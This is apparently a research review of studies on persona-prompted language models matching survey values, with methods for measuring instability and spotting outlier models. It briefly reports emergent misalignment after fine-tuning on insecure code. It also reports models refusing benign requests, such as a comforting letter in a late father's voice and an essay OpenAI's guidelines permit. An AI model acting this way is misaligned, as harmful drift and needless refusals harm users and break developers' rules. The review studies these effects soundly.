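In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small instruct models directly on the answers they wanted from a persona. The models played "a typical Singaporean" with a subgroup's traits and had to give that subgroup's most common answers to 214 questions. The answers came from 2,012 people in Singapore who took part in the World Values Survey.

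The training set covered 50 subgroups, such as Buddhists or Chinese women. The test set covered 48 new combinations, such as Chinese Buddhists or Malays aged 35 to 44. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for these new groups. It also shows how often, before fine-tuning, replies contained no usable number.

| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Unusable, before |
|---|---|---|---|
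| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4 | 68.5 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2 | 50.8 | 4.9 |
| SEA-LION-v3-8B | 53.0 | 64.2 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 42.7 | 45.6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2 | 66.1 | 0 |
| Sailor2-8B | 35.6 | 72.0 | 1.7 |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B | 44.0 | 69.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.4 | – | 0 |

Fine-tuning raised the small models' average accuracy from 45 to 62 percent, and five of the seven overtook GPT-4.1, which received no fine-tuning.

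Fine-tuning also removed almost all the unusable replies. Before it, Llama-3.2-3B gave no usable answer for any of the 98 subgroups when asked whether homosexuality or a man beating his wife is justifiable. Tan and colleagues attribute such failures to safety training. That is plausible for these two questions, but Sailor2 also gave no usable answer for any subgroup when asked how often people use a mobile phone or the internet, which are hardly sensitive subjects. There were too few unusable replies for their removal to account for most of the gain in accuracy.

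The test groups overlapped with the training data. The questions were the same as in training, and every Chinese Buddhist in the test set had contributed to the training answers for both Chinese people and Buddhists. On 49 of the 214 questions, all the subgroups had the same most common answer. A model could therefore improve a lot by learning Singapore's usual answer to each question and ignoring the persona. Comparing the models with a predictor that always gives the national answer would show how much the persona contributed. Testing the models on questions left out of training would show whether they had learned anything more general about the groups.

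Little of the improvement carried over to free text. When the small models explained their views in character, another language model judged whether their replies or GPT-4.1's better matched the group's values. Fine-tuning raised the small models' win rate by only 2.2 percentage points.

Tan and colleagues also report that fine-tuning widened the differences in error between subgroups, but this depends on how the gap is measured. They divide the gap between the best and worst groups by the worst group's error, so the ratio can rise even when all the errors shrink. Among the combinations of age and ethnicity, the average error ranged from 0.232 to 0.313 of the scale before fine-tuning and from 0.145 to 0.215 afterwards. The gap fell from 0.081 to 0.070, while the ratio rose from 0.26 to 0.33. Every group became more accurate, but the worst-served group's error fell by a smaller proportion.

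### Persona prompts against demographic fine-tuning

Researchers can also fine-tune a model for each group instead of using a persona prompt. OpinionGPT does this with Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini. Each group has its own adapter, a small set of added weights trained on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared OpinionGPT, a fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, with the original model, with and without a persona prompt. Each version answered 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times for each of ten groups, including men, Germans, conservatives and older people. Fine-tuning brought the response distributions closer to the real ones for all ten groups, and persona prompting did so for every group except liberals. Fine-tuning helped more than prompting for eight of the ten groups.

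Persona prompts made the answers even more uniform than the original model's and often produced the same reply every time. OpinionGPT's answers were more varied than the original model's, and often more varied than people's. Some of its advantage may therefore come from learning to write like Reddit users, who disagree a lot, rather than from learning the views of a particular group. An adapter trained on general Reddit posts would be a useful control.

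Williams and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers to different questions were related in the same way as people's. For every pair of questions, they calculated how closely the ten groups' average answers rose and fell together, both for people and for the models. They then correlated the two sets of results, so a perfect match would score 1. Persona prompting scored 0.158 and OpinionGPT 0.090. When they combined the questions into 12 topics, persona prompting scored 0.240 and OpinionGPT −0.018.

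Persona prompting did slightly better on this measure, though both methods did badly. With only ten groups, a few unusual averages can strongly affect the correlations, and the reported confidence intervals cover only the randomness of the model's replies. OpinionGPT's errors in the individual question correlations were slightly smaller (0.638 against 0.679). The result still shows that fine-tuning can improve the answers to separate questions without reproducing the correlations between them.

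### Insecure code and role-play

Training data can change how a model plays personas even if it contains no survey answers or descriptions of people. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four large models on code with security flaws. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Costa and Vicente also trained matching versions on secure code to separate the effect of the insecure examples from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

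They gave each version the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as 100 different personas, with ten repetitions. They also tested GPT-4o on the Big Five Inventory. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose either end of the scale.

| Questionnaire | Original model | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Big Five | 30% | 27% | 60% |

Training on insecure code raised moral susceptibility, the spread between personas' average answers, by an average of 70 percent across the four models. This increase doesn't show that the models got better at telling people apart, because answers that jump to the ends of a scale can also move the personas' averages further apart, and the personas are invented characters with no human answers for comparison.

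Fine-tuning on insecure code reduced moral robustness, the steadiness of repeated answers, by 75 percent, and fine-tuning on secure code reduced it by 60 percent. Robustness is the reciprocal of the average standard deviation, so the answers varied roughly 4 and 2.5 times as much, respectively. Even fine-tuning on harmless code therefore made role-play much less consistent.

The models hadn't simply become less capable, since none showed a detectable loss on a general knowledge test and GPT-4o still answered every question correctly in a simple lookup task that used the same response format. In two Qwen models, training on harmful medical, financial and sports advice also reduced robustness more than training on good medical advice did, although the increases in susceptibility were smaller and some were uncertain.

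Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's internal ability to represent different characters. In Qwen3-235B, the activations produced by 1,000 persona prompts varied along fewer effective dimensions after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code. The difference was about 7 percentage points in the final layer, but only half a point on average across all layers. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that the internal change caused the change in the model's answers. All the models they tested have at least 35 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in small models is unknown.

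### Does pretraining data explain the differences?

Some differences in values already exist before post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found them in reward models, which are built from language models and score possible replies during post-training. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest. The same developer trained both on the same human preferences.

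The pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B already showed the same pattern, with Gemma ranking words about relationships higher and Llama ranking words about individual achievement higher. Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from both families with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. Preference data therefore can't be its only source. The experiment traces the difference to the pretrained models, but these differ in more than their pretraining text, so it doesn't show that the text is the cause.

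The usual way to test the effect of pretraining data is to train several models that differ only in their data. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) does this with mixes of 25 to 400 languages and a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens. English scores on a reading test fell only slightly, from 38.2 percent with 25 languages to 37.3 percent with 400. When the sampling method gave rarer languages a larger share, the scores were lower, at 33.7 and 31.2 percent. These tests measure skills, so they can't show whether a different mix of languages would change a model's values or its response to a persona.

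In the persona studies, explanations based on pretraining data are still conjectures. Tan and colleagues attribute the models' better results with young, Chinese and Christian personas in Singapore to skewed pretraining data, but they didn't examine or change that data. They also suggest that regional pretraining gave SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asia, its advantage before fine-tuning. But Sailor2 and SeaLLMs, which also focus on the region, did no better than general-purpose models at that stage, and Sailor2 did worst of all.

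OLMo's pretraining text is public, so researchers can check how often it mentions a group or an opinion. But to learn whether those passages cause a particular answer, they would have to train another model without them, apply the same post-training to both models, and compare their answers with and without a persona.

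## How can a real outlier be told from a faulty measurement?

An outlier is a model whose result is far from those of comparable models on the same test. If the model really does behave differently, the result should reappear when a researcher measures the same thing in another way. A misleading measurement may come from unreadable replies, an unrepresentative prompt template or random variation between runs. A statistical rule can show how unusual a score is, but finding the cause takes further tests.

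### How far is far?

The 13 small models that Schwager and colleagues tested with reworded prompts are a convenient comparison set. Each model's score is the average distance, in scale steps, between its answers to two wordings. On the Big Five, Qwen3-0.6B has the highest score, 1.053, followed by Llama-3.2-1B with 0.815.

The modified z-score compares a model's distance from the median with the distance that is typical in the set. The median of the 13 scores is 0.626. The median of the models' distances from 0.626, ignoring their direction, is 0.047. This second figure is the median absolute deviation, and

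modified z = 0.6745 × (score − median) / median absolute deviation.

This gives 0.6745 × 0.427 / 0.047 = 6.1 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.6745 × 0.189 / 0.047 = 2.7 for Llama-3.2-1B. The factor of 0.6745 makes the result comparable to an ordinary z-score, because the median absolute deviation of a normal distribution is 0.6745 standard deviations. Iglewicz and Hoaglin's *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* suggests a cutoff of 3.5 in either direction. By that rule, Qwen3-0.6B is an outlier and Llama-3.2-1B is not.

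An ordinary z-score, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would not flag Qwen3-0.6B as an outlier. The model's own score raises both, so its z-score is only 2.8, below the common cutoff of 3. In a set of n models, no ordinary z-score can exceed (n − 1)/√n, so no model can reach 3 in a set of ten or fewer, and many persona studies are that small.

A modified z-score can change even when the model's own result hardly does:

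| Model | Big Five, scale steps | Modified z | Dark Triad, scale steps | Modified z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.053 | 6.1 | 1.058 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.815 | 2.7 | 0.803 | 0.8 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.504 | −1.8 | 0.516 | −4.7 |

Ministral-3-3B scores almost the same on both questionnaires but is an outlier only on the Dark Triad. Most of the other models were less steady on that questionnaire and their scores were closer together, which left Ministral further from the group.

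The choice of comparison set matters just as much. Qwen3-0.6B's modified z is only 1.7 among the three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The model is unusual among small open-weight models, but there is little evidence that it is unusual for its size.

### An order for the checks

The checks below begin with those that are cheap and could make the later ones pointless.

1. Count the invalid output. Every later figure depends on the replies that remain, and counting the losses requires no new runs.
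2. Repeat the same prompt several times. The differences between runs set a noise level that any effect of a persona or a new wording has to exceed.
3. Run the no-persona control. If the odd result is still there, it belongs to the model's default and not to its portrayal of the person.
4. Vary the wording and the order of the options. A result that appears with only one template can't support a general claim about the model.
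5. Change the readout, for example from option probabilities to written answers. This can reveal a model whose written answer differs from its most probable option.
6. Compare the model with its base version and with siblings of other sizes. This helps to locate the source of a behavior, so it makes sense only once the earlier checks suggest that the behavior is real. It also comes late because base models need a different prompt format, which can introduce new artifacts.

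*When Synthetic Users Fail* shows why the second check should come before the fourth. When the same General Social Survey prompt ran twice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.1 percent of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 2.6 percent. Reversing the answer options changed 9.8 and 10.8 percent. Rewriting the list of demographic traits as a sentence changed about 9 percent, so random variation between runs can't explain most of the changes caused by reordering or rewording.

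A researcher also needs to run the checks on some models with ordinary scores, because two errors can cancel out and produce an ordinary score. Someone who checks only surprising results, and keeps adjusting the prompt until the odd model looks normal, will conclude that the models agree whether or not they do.

### When unreadable replies look like instability

In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) measured how much a model's results when it adopts a persona depend on the experimental settings. Five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, answered about 5,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, everyday social reasoning and etiquette in different countries. They answered under 41 persona conditions, including "a lawyer", "a religious person" and no persona. The 48 settings combined four ways of introducing the persona, four task instructions and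 three temperatures.

All the questions have correct answers, so this isn't a survey of values. The three measures are still useful because they separate kinds of instability that a single average would combine.

Accuracy instability is the expected difference in accuracy between two settings:

accuracy instability = average of |accuracy in setting i − accuracy in setting j| over all pairs of settings.

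Outcome instability measures how much the ranking of the personas changes. For each persona, Guerra-Solano and Li take the standard deviation of its rank across settings, giving each setting a weight w:

w = standard deviation of the personas' accuracies in that setting

outcome instability = average standard deviation of rank × average w.

The weights reduce the influence of settings in which all the personas do about equally well, where a trivial difference can change the order.

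Correctness instability measures whether a persona gets the same questions right each time:

correctness instability = 1 − (questions right in every setting / questions right in at least one setting).

The team averages the accuracy and correctness measures over personas. Suppose a persona gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right in one setting and questions 2, 3 and 4 right in another. Its accuracy instability is 0, but it gets only two of the four questions right both times, so its correctness instability is 50 percent.

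| Model | Mean accuracy | Accuracy instability, points | Outcome instability | Correctness instability | Unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.1% | 3.7 | 18.8 | 99.96% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 3.0 | 5.8 | 78.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 | 14.3 | 98.6% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 57.7% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 52.8% | 0.1% |

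The high figures for correctness instability depend heavily on the number of settings, because one wrong answer in 48 keeps a question from counting as always correct. If a model had a 98 percent chance of answering each question correctly in each setting, independently of the others, it would get only 0.98^48, or about 38 percent, of the questions right every time. Its correctness instability would be about 62 percent, higher than Qwen2.5-7B's. When Guerra-Solano and Li used 12 settings instead of 48, the figure for Qwen2.5-14B fell from 52.8 to 32.1 percent. These values are comparable only between models tested in the same settings.

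Qwen2.5-1.5B has the least stable accuracy and gives more unreadable replies than any other model tested. These replies count as wrong answers. Guerra-Solano and Li acknowledge these parsing errors but conclude that they are too few to explain the differences in performance. Their own figures are evidence against this conclusion for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table below shows the model's accuracy recalculated from the readable replies alone.

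| Introduction of the persona | Unreadable | Correct, all replies | Correct, readable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a lawyer" | 13.2% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| "You are a lawyer." | 16.1% | 45.1% | 53.8% |
| Adopt the identity of a lawyer | 20.5% | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Mirror a lawyer's knowledge and abilities | 25.5% | 40.5% | 54.4% |

Accuracy over all replies falls by 6 points from the first introduction to the last, but accuracy among readable replies hardly changes. The longer introductions seem mainly to have made the model worse at writing its answer in the required format. The range in accuracy across task instructions also shrinks, from 11.3 to 3.2 points, when only readable replies are counted. This doesn't prove that formatting errors caused the differences, because the unreadable replies may have been to harder or easier questions than the rest.

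Accuracy can vary even when replies are readable. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy among readable replies from about 55.5 to 51.5 percent. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen had almost no unreadable replies, yet its accuracy was less stable than the 7-billion-parameter model's. Guerra-Solano and Li suggest that the larger model benefited more from the two instructions that asked for an explanation, and its accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher with them. A model can therefore look unstable because some prompts help it more than others.

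### Qwen3-0.6B and the task instruction

Unreadable output doesn't explain Qwen3-0.6B's high score in the experiment by Schwager and colleagues. The model put 9.5 percent of its probability on tokens other than the answer options, less than most of the other models did. Ministral-3-8B put 33.5 percent there and got an ordinary score. Run-to-run noise doesn't explain the high score either, because the experiment read the probabilities directly instead of randomly sampling answers.

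In the wording check, the persona explained almost none of the variation in this model's answers, while the task instruction changed them a great deal. The content of the questions seems to have mattered little to this instability. If the model had been responding to the items, some should have produced much steadier answers than others, but its scores across the 220 combinations of persona and Big Five item had a standard deviation of only 0.029, compared with 0.170 to 0.286 for the four larger models in the same family.

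One unusual instruction could account for most of the model's score. With five instructions, about 32 percent of all prompt pairs combine a given instruction with one of the other four. If that instruction moved every answer from one end of the scale to the other, the average distance would be 0.32 × 4 = 1.28 steps, which is more than the model's actual score. Recalculating the score with each instruction removed in turn would show whether the result depends on a single instruction.

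Within the Qwen3 family, the scores fall sharply as models grow to 4 billion parameters, which suggests that size is part of the explanation. Schwager and colleagues didn't reverse the answer options, collect written answers, test base models or include a prompt without a persona. The evidence still supports calling Qwen3-0.6B a real outlier in its sensitivity to these prompts. Any personality profile drawn from its answers would be a faulty measurement, because it would mostly reflect the instruction.

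### Llama-3.1-8B and the missing replies

Llama-3.1-8B's stereotyping index in *When Synthetic Users Fail* is an even more extreme outlier by modified z-score, at 8.2 compared with 6.1 for Qwen3-0.6B. The index measures how much more strongly demographic groups predict a model's answers than they predict people's answers. When the models wrote out answer distributions for the World Values Survey, Llama-3.1-8B's median index was 0.376, and the other three models' medians were 0.054, 0.056 and 0.103.

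This result fails the first check, because so many replies were invalid that the index is based on a single question-group pair. The other models' medians cover 24 to 30 pairs, so another model might have an equally high index on that one pair without its median showing it.

Changing the readout reverses the finding. With single answers, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest index of the four models, with a modified z of −1.8. A researcher who saw only the distribution results might call it the strongest stereotyper in the study.

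To repair the measurement, researchers could restrict the output format and then compare all four models on the same pairs. Until then, the results show only that this model usually failed to produce a readable distribution under that prompt and token limit, which is not evidence of how it treats social groups.

### Mistral-7B and the wording of the choice

Mistral-7B strongly preferred local customs in the study by Borah and colleagues. This result is harder to classify because it passes several checks. The table shows how often the model let a personal preference override a custom.

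| Version of the test | Preference allowed |
|---|---|
| Main test, no age or gender given | 0.2% |
| Main test, age and gender given | 0.1% |
| Main test, plain instruction | 0.02% |
| Main test, told to balance customs and preferences | 0.76% |
| Main test, average of those two instructions | 0.39% |
| Same average, 24-billion-parameter sibling | 1.61% |
| Survey, what most people would consider appropriate | 8.5% |
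| Survey, what the model would do itself | 42.6% |

Removing the demographic details made almost no difference, so the pattern doesn't depend on a particular kind of person. The larger model in the same family behaved similarly, as did the 7-billion-parameter model in both collections of scenarios. Borah and colleagues randomized the option order in the main test, so a preference for the first or last option can't explain the result. They don't report repeated runs, but noise is unlikely to produce near-unanimous answers across so many scenarios.

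The pattern does not hold in the survey that the team also gave to people. Mistral chose the preference 8.5 percent of the time when asked what most people would consider appropriate, close to the 9.7 percent for Llama and GPT-5.4-mini and above Qwen's 3.4 percent. When asked what it would do itself, it chose the preference more often than any model except OLMo. Option order affected these answers too, but even in the less favorable order Mistral chose the preference 19 percent of the time, far above the rates in the main test.

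Only the main test labels one reply as following culture. Its prompt also asks what the actor should do, and Mistral may treat "should" as a question about what is proper. Researchers could separate the effects of the label and the wording by running the same scenarios in both formats and changing one element at a time. They could also check the option probabilities in the main test to see whether Mistral gave the customary reply nearly all the probability or only slightly favored it.

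The base version gives a partial clue about where the behavior comes from. Of the five open-weight models, Mistral moved furthest towards the custom from its base version to its instruct version.

Whether the modified z-score marks Mistral as an outlier depends on the scale and the prompt. Under the plain instruction, the six models allowed preferences in anywhere from 0.02 percent of cases (Mistral) to 36 percent, and OLMo was also close to zero, at 2 percent. Because the rates are so widely scattered, Mistral's modified z is only −0.7. Converting the rates to log odds, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent, changes it to −4.1. With the instruction to balance customs and preferences, it is −2.3 on the log-odds scale. Reporting Mistral's actual rates in both tests is therefore more informative.

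### Outliers by majority

Researchers can also define an outlier by how many other models disagree with it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, did this with 12 commercial models: five Claude models, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing exactly what a user asks and giving sound business advice. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described seven kinds of response, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favoring it (6). An automated classifier then matched each model's response to one of these descriptions.

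A response is an outlier if its score differs by at least 4 points from those of at least 9 of the 11 other models. This rule needs no median or standard deviation, and because it applies to individual responses, it can catch odd behavior that an average would hide. But it can never flag a neutral response, scored 3, because no other score is 4 points away. For the same reason, it can't flag any response when most of the other models are neutral.

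Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers, apparently for different reasons. When an undecided voter asked for a one-sided recommendation in the US presidential election, Grok named a candidate. Some Claude models stood out by refusing requests that most others accepted, such as writing a comforting letter in the voice of the user's late father. Counting outliers would not show this difference, so Zhang and colleagues also read the responses.

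The rule is less likely to flag models from large families. The set includes four other models from the same family for each Claude or OpenAI model. If all five agree, at most seven other models can disagree with them, so the rule can never flag a trait that the whole family shares. It flags a Claude model only if at least two other Claude models also disagree with it. Grok and Gemini are the only models from their families, which may account for part of Grok's high count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count is more striking because the rule is less likely to flag a Claude model.

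The counts don't apply to small open-weight models, but the rule could if the set included models from enough developers, and perhaps if each model family were counted only once.

### Small, related and sometimes mistaken comparison sets

With only four to six models, either method can mislead. If three of four scores lie close together, the median absolute deviation is tiny, so a modest difference in the fourth looks very large. An extreme model may also fail to stand out when the scores are widely scattered. Plotting all the scores and reporting each one's uncertainty is more useful than applying a cutoff to so few points.

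Adding more sizes of the same model helps less than adding unrelated models. Five of the 13 models in the experiment by Schwager and colleagues are from the Qwen3 family. In the earlier calculation, the median is Qwen3-8B's value, and the median absolute deviation is Qwen3-14B's distance from that median. Leaving out the other four Qwen3 models lowers Qwen3-0.6B's modified z from 6.1 to 5.1, so the conclusion holds in this case. Repeating the calculation without the other models in the same family is a quick way to check whether that family has determined what counts as normal.

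A large and varied set of models can still agree on the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. They judged that the refusals conflicted with OpenAI's published guidelines, under which models should present perspectives from anywhere on the opinion spectrum. A model that wrote the essay would have been an outlier, but closer to its guidelines. Such cases were rare when the models' responses differed little. A majority of three AI judges found all five models in breach in only 0.7 percent of those scenarios, compared with 9.7 percent of the scenarios where responses differed most. Any two judges agreed on only about 70 percent of responses, so the exact rates are uncertain.

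Human answers can show that a consensus among models on a social question is mistaken. In one scenario from Borah and colleagues, a bus passenger in Argentina can offer a seat or stay seated for comfort. About 73 percent of the human answers favored staying seated, but the models never chose it. A single model that agreed with the human majority would have looked like an outlier.

Differing from the other models isn't a sign of accuracy either. All four models in *When Synthetic Users Fail* exaggerated the differences between groups, with median gaps 1.3 to 4.7 times those among humans across both surveys. Llama-3.1-8B stereotyped least when it gave single answers, but on the General Social Survey it was also the worst of the four at predicting individuals. A model that makes little use of the persona will stereotype less without representing anyone better.
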